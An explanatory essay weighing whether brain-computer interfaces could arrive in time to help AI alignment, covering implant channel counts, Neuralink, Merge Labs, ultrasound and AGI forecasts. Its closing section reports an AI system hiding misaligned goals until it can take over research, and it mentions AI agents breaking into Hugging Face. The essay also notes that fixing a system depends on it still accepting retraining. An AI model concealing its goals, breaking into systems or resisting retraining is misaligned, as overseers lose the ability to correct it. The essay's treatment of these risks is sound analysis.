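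All three could start with a few people connected to the leading AI system, which would avoid the ten years of distribution. The lead time might be three years, with one to train the people and two to build them into the system and test the result. But a few merged people at one company would have no control over a rival's AI system with nobody connected to it. OpenAI describes the mission of Merge Labs as "bridging biological and artificial intelligence", which fits Musk's version and all of niplav's. Until a company chooses one of these versions, nobody can say how much bandwidth its interface needs or when the interface would come too late.

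### Brain data for training AI

AI systems learn about people mostly from what people write, and writing captures only a small part of what goes on in someone's head. In Long's third category, alignment aid, AI systems would also learn from recordings of brain activity. Most of the ideas in this category came from the AI-safety researcher Evan Hubinger. He suggested estimating how much meaningful information half an hour of recording would yield compared with half an hour of typing.

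One idea is to train an AI system to predict a person's sentences together with some of the brain signals that accompany them, in the hope that it would arrive at the same words by a more human process. Another is to record people's brain activity while they judge an AI system's answers. A yes or no carries one bit, but a recording might show that the judge found an answer funny, slightly disgusting and acceptable overall. Few people could report on fifteen such scales at once. A third idea is to use the recordings to work out what people value, by ruling out explanations that fit their behaviour but not their brain activity.

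A brain signal alone doesn't reveal what a person feels, which is a problem for all of these ideas. Researchers would have to show people things that disgust or amuse them, ask what they feel, and match the answers to the recordings. Some of the relevant regions lie deep in the brain, where sensors outside the skull pick up little.

This use still has the lowest hardware requirements. It requires only reading brain activity, and Long thought that existing devices worn outside the skull might be enough, though he did not know what resolution it would take. *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* describes proposals that would involve very different numbers of people, from collecting a large set of labelled recordings to measuring the well-being of all humanity with cheap interfaces. One reader of that summary suggested that the skin sensors in a smartwatch might supply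 a good enough signal of fear or disgust. If so, nobody would need a brain-computer interface for this purpose. Ratings from one to ten, facial expressions and heart rate are also much cheaper to collect than brain data, which would have to add something they miss.

Shulman sees little point in using interfaces as a direct tool for alignment. He argues that an AGI trying to help would understand ordinary speech very well, and that people are limited more by how fast they think than by how fast they communicate. This is a good argument about AI that is already trying to help, but it is less relevant to whether brain data could help developers give an AI system that goal in the first place, which they would have to do during training.

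The deadline is therefore the last training run in which people can still determine what the system will pursue. If researchers need two years to find out which signals improve training, a year to record enough people, and another year to build the data into the training process, the device must exist four years before that run. Developers may not recognize that run until it is over, and they could correct the system later only if it still accepted retraining.

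### Checking whether leaders mean what they say

Shulman doubts that interfaces would enhance adults much, but he suggested another use for them in his comment under *We have to Upgrade*. The leaders of the United States and China might use mind-reading to verify that each was telling the truth about a treaty on AGI. Both governments might prefer a joint halt to a race but keep racing because each suspects the other of planning to cheat. Each leader would answer questions about the treaty while a device trusted by both sides recorded the leader's brain activity, and a decoder would estimate whether the answers were honest.

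A moderately good test could make a real difference. Suppose one side thinks there is a 70% chance that the other side's leader is sincere, and the test is right for 90% of honest people and 90% of liars. If the leader passes, the chance of sincerity rises to about 95%, but only to about 81% if coaching lets half of all liars pass. These numbers are invented, but the worry about coaching has some basis. People in the brain-scanner experiments on language could deliberately spoil the decoding, and a head of government would have an intelligence service to help with that.

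A treaty also needs more than sincerity. An honest leader can change their mind, lose office, or not know what a secret laboratory is doing. The test would work best alongside inspections, and the two sides would have to repeat it.

The device would only need to read from the brain and give little more than a yes or no, so reliability matters far more than bandwidth. The perhaps few dozen people who would have to take the test would be unlikely to agree to brain surgery, especially with equipment a rival had helped design, so the sensor would probably have to stay outside the skull. If the two governments needed two years to test the device together and one to conclude the treaty, the lead time would be three years. A treaty against building superintelligence is useless once somebody has built it, but the device could still help with a treaty on how governments use superintelligence, if they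 control it.

### Better brain data as a path to emulation

Neuroscientists have poor access to living human brains, which niplav thinks holds the whole field back. Interfaces would give them more data and let them test ideas faster. A better understanding of the brain could then make whole brain emulation possible before AI passes a point of no return. Emulated researchers would largely share human values and might run faster or more cheaply than people. If they ran ten times as fast, they could do ten years of alignment research in one. A single volunteer's brain could be enough, since anyone who can run an emulation can copy it. However, a team copied from one person would share that person's blind spots.

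The interface helps only at the beginning of this process. tsvibt points out that scientists have some grasp of what happens in a neuron within a second, but know little about processes that last more than about five seconds, on which thinking also depends. Engineers would fill the gaps with whatever seemed to work, and the resulting mind might not have the values of the person it came from. This is especially likely because the deeper brain structures most involved in values are harder to model than the cortex.

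Partial success at brain emulation is also a danger. Both tsvibt and Shulman warn that researchers who understood parts of the brain well enough could use that knowledge to build AGI before they could emulate anyone. In that case, their work would have made AGI arrive sooner.

If emulation took fifteen years of research after the first suitable interface, and the emulated researchers needed one year for their work, the lead time would be sixteen years. That is the longest of any use in these examples, even though the final step is the fastest. Shulman considers emulation relatively promising to attempt with the help of early AGI, which might greatly shorten the lead time by doing most of the fifteen years of research quickly. The interface could then arrive around the same time as AGI or somewhat later, as long as the AGI was willing to help and nobody had yet developed it into a system that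 was unwilling.

### How the 2023 workshop ranked the approaches

Sixteen technical researchers and other specialists met for two hours at the January 2023 workshop. They sorted their ideas into six groups: extracting human knowledge from brain data, enhancing people, studying how people form values, cyborgism (combining human thinking with AI, for example by gradually integrating the two), whole brain emulation, and using brain signals as a reward for AI systems. Treaty verification was not one of the groups.

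The participants split into teams, and each team ranked the six approaches on impact, feasibility or timeline. Impact meant how much an approach would help alignment if it were certain to succeed, regardless of when. Feasibility meant how likely an approach was to work if good enough neurotechnology and AI methods existed. For the timeline, the participants assumed that neuroscience would go very well and estimated how long the interfaces would take to develop. The approaches ranked highest on impact were also ranked the least feasible and the slowest. Cyborgism was an exception, because the participants thought it would be slow and difficult but would not have an especially large impact. One reader of the summary objected that much of cyborgism needs no implant and that companies could make money from the tools.

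Nobody chose to join the cost team, so the organizers quickly ranked the approaches by cost themselves. They found that cheaper approaches tended to be more feasible, but saw no clear relation between cost and impact or time. They advised caution about these results, and caution is also warranted for the other rankings. With only six items, a fairly strong correlation can easily arise by chance.

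The definitions also leave out whether an approach would arrive in time, which matters most for the timing argument. An approach could rank first for impact and still be worthless because it would arrive five years too late. The participants did agree that an approach becomes less likely to contribute the longer its development takes relative to AGI. Estimates of the time left can also change quickly. Foresight Institute's *Alignment Perspectives @ WBE Workshop 2023*, a summary of a talk by one of the workshop's organizers, reports that she had cut her estimate of the time until dangerous AI from ten years to five. A device ready in four years would be in time for uses with a lead time of up to six years under the first estimate, but only up to one year under the second.

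The lead times below come from the illustrative figures above. They count back from each use's own deadline, which may fall well before superintelligence.

| Use | Capability needed | Illustrative lead time | Could arrival soon after superintelligence count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhanced researchers | Reading and writing, with thousands to hundreds of millions of channels, in ten or more people | 12 years | Only if superintelligence stayed correctable for years |
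| Enhanced negotiators | The same, in a few people | 4 years | Not for a pause before superintelligence |
| Merge for everyone | Reading and writing across much of the brain, in billions of people | 10 years for the first billion | Yes, if people stayed safe while the device spread |
| Merge for a few people | Reading a few bits for values; fast reading for policies; reading and writing at high bandwidth for cognition | 3 years | Only if developers could still rebuild the AI system |
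| Brain data for training AI | Reading, perhaps from outside the skull, in anything from a group of volunteers to all of humanity | 4 years before the decisive training run | Only if the system still accepted retraining |
| Treaty verification | Very reliable reading of a few bits, in a few dozen people | 3 years | Not for a treaty against building it; possibly for one on its use |
| Path to emulation | Very detailed reading, in at least one person | 16 years, or far less with help from AGI | Yes, if the AI was willing to help and people still had a say |

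## How to estimate when a powerful enough interface could exist

Counting back from a deadline gives the date by which a device must exist. Whether it can exist by then depends on how far today's implants fall short of what the argument requires. For most uses, they fall very far short. The gap is easiest to see in the number of channels, but that number is a poor guide to how much an implant could help someone think.

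### Implants in late 2026

Very few people have an implanted interface. According to The Executive Brief's *Neuronal implants jump from 67 to ~150 people*, a survey of all trials from 1998 to the end of 2023 found 67 volunteers, and the neuroscientist Mariska Vansteensel now estimates about 150. Infobae's *Exingeniero de Neuralink lanzó startup que compite con empresas de chips cerebrales* (2026) puts the number in clinical trials at barely a hundred.

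Silverman (2026) reported in November, in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, that more than 30 people have Neuralink's device. A robot inserts 64 flexible threads into the brain, with 1,024 electrodes that record brain activity. According to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), a fan site's summary of the company's announcements, several participants have reached 8 to 10 bits per second, the average range for an able-bodied person using a mouse, and one passed 10 bits per second in his first week. The site also reports that participants typed up to 40 words per minute by imagining finger movements that stood for letters.

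In the first patient, some threads pulled out of the tissue. Neuralink then changed its methods. It says the signal was better in 18 of the next 20 people and that the device has caused no serious adverse events. In December The Drey Dossier, a newsletter critical of the company, complained that Neuralink had still not published the peer-reviewed paper it had promised on its human trials. Until it does, outsiders have to rely on the company's word for these figures.

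Neuralink's competitors put their sensors in different places. The channel counts below are approximate, and most come from a survey by the writer of the LessWrong series on enhancing a small group.

| Company | Where the sensor sits | Channels | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuralink | On threads in the cortex | 1,024 | More than 30 people |
| Synchron | In a blood vessel next to the motor cortex | 16 | Trials in people with paralysis |
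| Paradromics | On fine wires in the cortex | 421 per device | First surgery on a person completed |
| Precision Neuroscience | On a thin film that lies on the brain | Up to 4,096 | Recordings in people |
| Science Corporation | On a chip carrying living neurons | About 1,000 | Research |
| Merge Labs | Outside the brain tissue, using ultrasound | No comparable count | Research |

Synchron avoids opening the skull but gets fewer channels, while Precision's electrodes sit farther from the neurons because they don't pierce the brain. PC Gamer's *A new brain computer interface from the co founder of Neuralink* reported that Precision's 4,096 electrodes doubled a record another group had set a year earlier. Some accounts say Paradromics has about 1,600 channels, which would be consistent with four of its devices implanted in one person.

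Writing to the brain is less advanced than reading from it. Neurotech Reports' *BCI Competitors Race to Rack Up Human Participants* describes a 1,680-channel stimulation chip that Neuralink has designed for Blindsight, its planned visual implant for blind people. Even if every channel worked, the wearer would presumably see only a coarse pattern of light spots. Nobody has a comparable device for writing memories or ideas to the brain.

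An implant also has to last. *From Neurons to Conversation* (2026), a review of speech interfaces, explains that electrode failures, small movements of the brain and the body's reaction to electrodes can degrade the signal over months or years. The enhanced researcher in the earlier example would need a device that lasted twelve years or could be replaced safely.

### The distance to a few hundred million connections

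The LessWrong writer argues that enhancement needs a few hundred million connections. A few thousand are enough to work out how fast someone wants to move a pointer or which speech sound they intend, because engineers know what to look for and where in the brain to record it. But a device that enlarged working memory or passed thoughts between people would have to exchange signals in the form the brain itself uses, which no engineer can specify in advance. The figure is a guess, but it isn't absurd, since a similar number of fibres join the two halves of the brain.

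Heat makes such a device difficult to build. *Bidirectional Wireless Communication for Weakly Coupled Implantable Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) sets the limit for lasting warming of brain tissue at about 1°C. Within that limit, an implant of a few cubic centimetres can use about 0.07 watts in total. With a million channels, it would have to transmit about 10 billion bits per second, and the paper's target is for transmission to use less than a trillionth of a joule per bit.

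At the same data rate per channel, 300 million channels would produce 3 trillion bits per second. A link that used a trillionth of a joule per bit would draw 3 watts, more than 40 times the limit for the whole implant, even without counting the amplifiers. The device could compress the data before sending it, but compression also takes power.

The LessWrong writer would get around this with several optical fibres, an external power supply and probably a pump that moves coolant between the skull and a radiator. The writer doubts that regulators or insurers would accept cables and pipes permanently coming out of a person's head, especially if the person wants the interface to help solve alignment rather than to treat a medical condition.

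Inserting electrodes also destroys brain tissue. Sumner Norman, a neuroscientist who has since co-founded Merge Labs, wrote in a LessWrong comment that even in the best case, electrode implants in people would have tens of thousands of channels within five years. He doubted that they could ever cover the brain, and cited the "butcher number", a measure proposed by the neuroscientist Markus Meister of how many neurons a device destroys for each one it records. The number is about 200 for the Utah array, the rigid grid of electrodes used in many academic trials, and about 2.5 for Neuropixels, a much finer research probe. Recording 300 million neurons at the Utah array's rate would destroy 60 billion, or about 70% of the brain's neurons. At the Neuropixels rate it would destroy 750 million, which is less than 1%, but healthy volunteers would be unlikely to agree to that.

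### Extrapolating the number of channels

If the number of channels keeps doubling at a steady rate, the time to reach a target is:

years = log₂(target ÷ start) × doubling time

Going from 1,000 channels to 300 million takes log₂(300,000), or about 18.2 doublings. The result then depends on the doubling time.

The best-known estimate comes from Stevenson and Kording (2011), who reported in *How advances in neural recording affect data analysis* that the number of neurons researchers can record at once has doubled about every seven years. According to Musacchio (2026), in *Revisiting the Moore's law of Neuroscience, 15 years later*, they plotted neuron counts from 56 studies spanning about five decades on a logarithmic scale and fitted a line with a doubling time of 7.4 years, give or take 0.4. They predicted recordings of about 1,000 neurons within 15 years, and those are now routine in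 animals.

Later fits give shorter doubling times. Stevenson has since revised his figure to six years. xcorr's *Accelerating progress in brain recording tech* (2021) got 4.5 years from a larger dataset, using a method that gives more weight to recent, larger recordings. A model in which progress accelerates fitted the data better and gave a current doubling time of 3.6 years. Stevenson then reanalysed the data and got 4.5 to 5.6 years, depending on his assumptions. The newest of these fits, in *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), gives 5.2 years for electrodes, using recordings made since 1990, and 1.6 years for imaging, which uses light to record neurons.

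| Doubling time | Basis | Years needed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.4 years | Stevenson and Kording | 135 | 2161 |
| 5.2 years | *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, electrodes | 95 | 2121 |
| 3.6 years | xcorr, accelerating model | 66 | 2092 |
| 2 years | Assumed, roughly the pace of computer chips | 36 | 2062 |
| 1.6 years | *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, imaging | 29 | 2055 |
| 1 year | Assumed | 18 | 2044 |

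All the measured rates for electrodes put the target in the 2090s or later. The imaging rate puts it in the 2050s, but that rate mostly reflects experiments on animals. Scientists make the animals' neurons fluorescent and view them through a window in the skull or in transparent tissue. Light scatters in the brain, so imaging in people would not reach far below the surface.

The fits also count neurons in any species, and human implants lag behind. The first person to receive a Utah array for computer control, in 2004, had 96 electrodes. Neuralink's first patient, in 2024, had 1,024. That is 3.4 doublings, or one every 5.9 years. At that rate, the target would be about 107 years away. Neuralink had already shown a laboratory system with 3,072 electrodes in 2019, three times as many as its first patient received five years later (McGill, 2026).

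A company that spends heavily may beat the historical trend. McGill, citing a personal blog, reports that Neuralink's roadmap calls for more than 3,000 channels in 2026, 10,000 in 2027 and 25,000 in 2028. Going from 1,024 channels in 2024 to 25,000 in 2028 would mean doubling every ten or eleven months, and at that pace the channel count would reach 300 million around 2040. But in September 2026 the review of speech interfaces still described Neuralink's implant as having 1,024 electrodes.

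The estimate depends as much on how many connections are needed as on how fast the number grows. If tsvibt is right that a million connections would have a major effect on problem-solving, ten doublings are enough. That would take 52 years at the newest rate for electrodes, or 20 years if the number doubled every two years. If tens of thousands of connections between the right areas were enough, Neuralink's roadmap would reach that number by about 2028, although tsvibt's scheme also requires writing to the brain. Nobody has tested any of these thresholds, so uncertainty about the number needed is enough to shift the estimate by several decades.

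xcorr's accelerating model shows how fragile the longer extrapolations are. It projects an average of a million recorded neurons by 2045. Reaching 300 million from there takes another eight doublings or so, which is 30 years if the doubling time stays at 3.6 years, and less if progress keeps accelerating. The earlier forecast of 1,000 neurons covered about two doublings, and its success is only weak evidence about the next eighteen.

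### Merge Labs and ultrasound

Merge Labs hopes to leave this curve by not using electrodes. It raised $252 million from OpenAI, Bain Capital, the game developer Gabe Newell and others, according to Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans*. AI News' *OpenAI invests in Merge Labs to advance brain computer interfaces* cites a source who told TechCrunch that OpenAI invested the most and that the round valued the company at $850 million. OpenAI will also work with Merge on AI models for scientific research, and expects AI to help interpret "limited and noisy signals" from the brain.

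Ultrasound can reach many centimetres into the brain, whereas most electrodes reach a few millimetres. Existing systems bounce sound off moving red blood cells to measure blood flow, which increases where neurons are active. *Applications of functional ultrasound brain-computer interfaces in neurological diseases* (Zhang, 2026) gives a resolution of about a tenth of a millimetre. A brain of 1.2 litres contains about 1.2 billion cubes of that width, so a system covering all of it would have more than enough channels for the LessWrong target.

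Each cube would hold about 70 neurons, though, and the system would measure only their combined effect on the blood. Blood flow also responds slowly. Zhang puts the effective time resolution at one to two seconds, while neurons signal in thousandths of a second. A billion such channels could show which areas were active but miss most of what the neurons were doing.

Merge wants to solve this with proteins that would sit in the neurons and make their activity more directly visible to ultrasound. The company has not said how it would deliver them. Core Memory assumes it would use gene therapy. It points out that no current gene therapy spreads widely enough through the brain, and that a dose for one adult would cost at least hundreds of thousands of dollars. The first device might lie on the membrane around the brain, so it would still need surgery. Co-founder Alex Blania expects the work to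 take "many years".

Ultrasound can write to the brain, but much more coarsely. Avvenire's *Ecografie e ultrasuoni* (2026) reports that in good conditions the beam can focus to a few millimetres. A cube of brain tissue three millimetres wide holds nearly two million neurons. According to Zhang, systems that both read and write with ultrasound are still proofs of concept, and nobody yet knows whether years of exposure are safe.

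The LessWrong writer thinks Merge is aiming for hundreds of millions to billions of connections, and that the technology is at least a decade away with massive help from AI, or 30 years away without it. Avvenire also expects solid results to take more than a decade. The LessWrong estimate gives 2036 or 2056, much earlier than the electrode trends suggest. But it is one person's judgement of a method whose central component Merge has not described.

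### Why more channels may not mean better thinking

The number of channels is already a weak predictor of useful bandwidth in patients. *Swapping-Centric Neural Recording Systems* (2024) puts the raw data from Neuralink's implant at 545 million bits per second, but users get about 10 useful bits per second from it. The man with ALS also communicated faster with his speech decoder than Neuralink's users did with imagined finger movements, although their implants had four times as many electrodes.

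The user's task can matter more than the hardware. *Cracking the neural code in humans* (Simons Foundation, 2022) describes a study in which a paralysed man produced 90 characters per minute by imagining writing letters by hand while researchers recorded about 200 neurons. That more than doubled the previous record for implants of this type. The researchers partly attributed the success to the curves and turns of handwriting, which produce richer brain activity than straight movements.

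Live in the Future's *421 Electrodes Just Outperformed 1,024* misleadingly compares Neuralink's 8 to 10 bits per second with more than 200 for Paradromics, which uses fewer electrodes. Neuralink's figure measures how much people managed to express. Paradromics tested how well a computer could tell from animals' brain activity which sounds they were hearing, so the animals didn't have to choose or express anything.

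Recording more neurons also brings diminishing returns. When Stevenson and Kording used the activity of some neurons to predict the firing of others, accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number recorded, so going from 1,000 to 2,000 neurons would help about as much as going from 100 million to 200 million. Musacchio notes that the two expected the gains to level off once a recording captured most of the relevant neurons. Their result concerns prediction rather than intelligence, but it gives no reason to expect a sudden leap in ability at a particular number of channels.

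A more basic objection is that the brain itself may limit the bandwidth. The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister argued in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025) that people act at about 10 bits per second whatever they do, even though their senses take in something like a billion bits per second. A very fast typist, for example, writes 120 words per minute, or about ten characters per second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which comes to about 10 bits per second. Zheng and Meister got similar figures for expert video gamers and for people who solve Rubik's cubes blindfolded. They predicted that Musk's brain would also communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second.

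Neuralink's best users now reach about that rate. This is a great achievement for a paralysed person, but if Zheng and Meister are right, someone with working hands has little more to gain. Shulman's point that people are limited by how fast they think leads to the same conclusion, because an implant that carries signals faster doesn't make neurons fire faster.

Nick Bostrom argued in the second chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014) that sending more data into the brain would not help unless the brain also got better at interpreting it. The eye sends the brain nearly 10 million bits per second, and a large part of the cortex specializes in making sense of them, so a screen is already an excellent way to get information into a brain. Since most of the brain is involved in interpreting data, Bostrom concluded that people would need a prosthesis for the whole brain, which he regarded as another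 name for artificial general intelligence.

He also doubted that anyone could download knowledge directly. Computers can exchange files because they share standard formats, but each brain develops its own way of representing ideas. A computer would have to learn how a particular brain does this before it could write anything complicated there. The months of training in the LessWrong scheme for linking two brains are meant to address this problem.

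The best reply is that 10 bits per second measures people's output, which is a poor measure of how well they think. A mathematician may spend a month finding an argument that takes three minutes to type. A device that helped find it in a week would be very valuable, even if typing it took just as long. Bandwidth inside the brain could therefore matter more than bandwidth between the brain and the world.

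Extending working memory is one example. People lose track of a long argument because they can hold only a few items in mind at once. A screen helps only partly, since they have to look back at it to bring each item to mind again. An implant that kept four more items available might allow a kind of reasoning that written notes don't. It would not need to transmit much data, but it would have to write to the right circuits in a form the brain could use, and nobody knows how to do that.

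Another possibility is for a computer to take a half-formed thought from one brain area, work on it and return the result to another area before the person has put the thought into words. Bostrom's objection has some force here, because the more of the thinking the computer does, the more the system depends on the AI and the less the brain adds. tsvibt's idea of wiring the brain to itself avoids this problem because all the thinking still happens in neurons, but the speed of neurons remains a limit.

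These replies make enhancement conceivable, but they also mean that we can't estimate when it will arrive from the number of channels. Improving working memory requires knowing which signals to write to the brain, and doubling the number of channels eighteen times would not provide that knowledge.

### Whether an implant has ever improved anyone's thinking

Bostrom described a study in rats that comes closest to enhancement. Researchers recorded from one part of the hippocampus, which is essential for forming memories, and stimulated another part that normally receives signals from the first. Their device learned the firing patterns for "left lever" and "right lever". When they blocked the natural connection, the device restored the rat's memory for the correct lever. When the connection was intact, sending an especially clear version of the pattern made the rat perform better than normal.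 The device used only a few dozen electrodes, but it had just two memories to distinguish.

Robert Hampson and colleagues tried a similar method in people with epilepsy in 2018. Doctors had placed electrodes in the patients' brains to find the source of their seizures. The patients saw a picture and later had to recognize it among others, while the device stimulated the hippocampus with a pattern derived from their own successful trials. Their performance improved by about 37% relative to baseline in the short-term test and about 35% in one with a longer delay.

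Youssef Ezzyat and colleagues, also in 2018, gave 25 patients lists of words to remember. A program estimated from their brain activity when they were likely to forget a word, and stimulated the side of the temporal lobe only then. This raised the probability of recall by 15% in relative terms, so someone who would have remembered ten words out of thirty would, on average, remember eleven or twelve.

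When and where the brain is stimulated seems to be crucial. Joshua Jacobs and colleagues found in 2016 that stimulating the hippocampus and a neighbouring region impaired memory. Bostrom also cited a study of people with Parkinson's disease in which those with deep brain implants did worse than controls on verbal fluency, attention and verbal memory, so an electrode that relieves one symptom can evidently impair other abilities.

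There is also some evidence that brain stimulation can improve executive function, the ability to plan, switch between tasks and concentrate. Nicholas Schiff and colleagues (2023) placed stimulating electrodes in the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, in six people with lasting problems after a brain injury. The five who completed the study got 15% to 52% faster at a test in which people connect numbers and letters in alternating order. With only five people and no comparison group, the study cannot rule out that practice or hope explains part of the improvement. ReEmerge (2026), a company that has licensed the method, plans a trial with up to 40 patients, but its announcement describes a single group, so that trial will not rule this out either.

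No published trial seems to have given a healthy person an implant to improve their mind. The patients in these studies had epilepsy or injured brains, so at least part of the benefit may come from repair. The gains were also on short laboratory tests, and nobody has shown that an implant helps anyone solve a hard research problem. Still, all these effects came from a small number of electrodes. If enhancement depends on stimulating a few places at the right moments, the extrapolation to 300 million channels is far too pessimistic, though the effects might then stay modest.

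### From a prototype to healthy users

Even a prototype that worked in animals would not be ready for healthy volunteers. Neuralink took about four and a half years to get from its 2019 demonstration to its first patient in January 2024. Almost three years later, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed it to start LINK, a pivotal trial in people with ALS, which is the late-stage study a company relies on when it asks for permission to sell a device. Silverman stresses that permission to start a pivotal trial is not approval of the implant.

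The trial follows each participant for 24 months, according to AiSeek's *Neuralink gains FDA approval for first pivotal brain‑computer implant trial* (2026). If Neuralink implants the last participant by the end of 2027 and the FDA takes a year to review the results, approval would come around the end of 2030, more than eleven years after the demonstration. It would cover a 1,024-channel device that only reads brain signals, and only for severely paralysed patients. The FDA might approve the device sooner based on earlier data, and a serious complication could delay approval.

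Other regulators may move faster. *成立半年融资近6亿元，超声脑机接口能否“弯道超车”* (钱, 2026), published in the Chinese business outlet Yicai in July, reported that China had approved one implanted interface, made by Neuracle. It also covers Gestala, a Chinese ultrasound company that hopes to have a device for chronic pain registered in the first half of 2028. Gestala's founder chose ultrasound partly because devices that need no surgery are certified sooner, and wants to move from hospital equipment to home devices and then to consumer products.

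It is harder for a regulator to justify approving brain implants for healthy people. A man who can barely speak may accept a risk of bleeding or infection that a healthy person has little reason to take. Bostrom thought only a very large improvement would persuade healthy people to have brain surgery. Will Biederman, who designed a chip that Neuralink licensed and now runs a rival company, Bridge Neurotech, told Infobae that nobody really wants a hole in the head. Bridge is therefore developing a wearable ultrasound device, but the skull distorts the sound.

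Neuralink nevertheless plans to implant healthy people by 2030, according to UNIAN's *Творець ChatGPT зайнявся розробкою технології об'єднання мозку людини з ШІ*. On the timetable above, the first patients could buy the device at about that time. American doctors are allowed to use an approved device for purposes the regulator has not reviewed, so healthy customers might not have to wait for a separate approval. This would work only for a device already on the market for patients, and it is not obvious which patients would need a machine with coolant pipes and 300 million connections.

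Surgery is another bottleneck. Musk wrote on the last day of 2025 that Neuralink would begin high-volume production in 2026 and automate its surgery almost entirely, in a post quoted by Becker's Hospital Review. The company had 21 participants in January 2026 and a little over 30 in November, so it implanted about one person a month. That rate would have to double about 23 times to reach the 100 million operations a year assumed earlier for a merge that includes everyone. Even if it doubled every year, this would take until about 2050.

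Ten volunteers could enter a small research trial, perhaps in a country with permissive rules, without waiting for market approval or automated surgery. If the LessWrong writer's estimate for Merge refers to a working prototype, and going from prototype to first human implant takes as long as it took Neuralink, the volunteers would get their implants around 2041 with massive AI help and around 2061 without it. If the estimate refers to a device that is ready for people, the dates would be 2036 and 2056. Recovery, training and the research itself would take more time after that.

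## How likely the interface is to arrive in time

If the estimates for ultrasound are right, ten volunteers could have a powerful interface sometime between 2036 and 2061. Forecasts for AGI range from 2027 to 2050. The ranges overlap, so the interface could arrive in time, but the forecasters who expect AGI soonest have recently had the better track record.

### Forecasts for automated AI research and AGI

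The AI Futures Project, the group that wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, publishes some of the most detailed forecasts. It focuses on a milestone it calls the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This falls well short of AGI, which the group defines as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

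Its August 2026 update describes a simple way to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive. The method starts from coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it, and assumes that the part of the uplift above 1 grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who leads the group, thinks that AI now doubles engineers' speed, that the excess over 1 doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder would mean an uplift of about 20:

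time left = log₂((20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)) × 5 months ≈ 21 months

Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028, but the inputs are uncertain. METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, but thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to join the study. Anthropic's employees put theirs at about 4 in an internal survey, and they probably overestimate it. Starting from 1.2 moves the date to May 2029, and starting from 4 moves it to September 2027. The doubling time affects the date even more. If it were ten months, the date would be early 2030.

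The group also extrapolates AI companies' revenue and the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, and both methods give similar dates. It also compares events with its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*. Events have moved at about 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. At 75%, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028. This agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the forecasters chose the inputs and admit that they may have unconsciously favoured numbers that fitted their existing views.

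The forecasters also disagree with one another. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028. His colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026). Brendan Halstead, who joined them for the August update, gives a 60% chance by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. He lowered both figures from those his model gave because it might have missed something. All the August forecasts assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, so they estimate the deadline if nobody acts to delay it.

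Executives at Google DeepMind also expect AGI soon. Its CEO, Demis Hassabis, said in October 2026 that AGI could come in two to three years, or by 2028 or 2029. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that in December 2025 he had said five to ten years. He has acknowledged that some of his urgent language is meant to make governments and the public take AI more seriously, which is a reason to discount it a little. His co-founder Shane Legg raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65% in November, Inc. Russia reports.

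Hassabis means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) describes his proposed test, in which developers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could work out general relativity. In April he said that AI systems still could not keep learning from experience, lost track of important information and made basic errors in reasoning.

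The investor Nathan Benaich makes a bolder prediction in his *State of AI Report 2026*, which ends its list of predictions for the next twelve months with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, objects that the report doesn't define AGI, so it is unclear how to score the prediction. Benaich judged that two of his ten predictions from the year before had come true, five had partly come true and three had failed.

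A Forecasting Research Institute survey in April and May 2026 produced one of the later forecasts. Its panel of experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events) gave a median date of 2050 for AGI. Lee explains that the institute's definition requires AI to outperform experts in the top 10% at 90% of non-physical tasks, for no more than five times what a person costs. Part of the gap between 2028 and 2050 therefore comes from different definitions. An AI company could replace its programmers long before AI was better and affordable at nearly everything that lawyers, accountants and architects do.

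Definitions don't explain all of the difference between forecasts, and recent experience favours the faster ones. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Almost everyone had expected slower progress, and superforecasters' predictions were among the slowest. Todd himself had estimated that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. The main exceptions were the leaders of AI companies, who were slightly too optimistic. Advances they expected within six months generally took six to 18. If Hassabis's two to three years stretched in the same way, AGI would arrive between 2028 and 2035.

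However, most of these comparisons concern test scores and revenue. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now. A loss of control, like those effects, would be a change in the wider world, so it might also lag behind test scores.

### Losing control before or after superintelligence

McCaleb's deadline is the date when people lose control, which could come before or after superintelligence. It would come before if a company unknowingly let misaligned AI systems take over its research. In a podcast interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo said that a very capable system might realize that its goals were wrong and hide this until it no longer needed to. By then it might have designed its successors. His median date for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* scenario,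 superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had not intervened. If both dates were right, an interface that appeared in 2029 would arrive a year before superintelligence but possibly after people had lost control.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, in July 2026. Rodriguez asked Kokotajlo why companies couldn't keep learning from their mistakes, as OpenAI presumably would from this one. Kokotajlo answered that people can't learn from failures that stay hidden until it is too late.

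Most people could also lose control to other people. Kokotajlo worries about a few company heads, or one president, commanding huge numbers of obedient AI systems. This too could happen before superintelligence, and interfaces would have to be widespread before then to prevent a monopoly, as Musk hopes they would.

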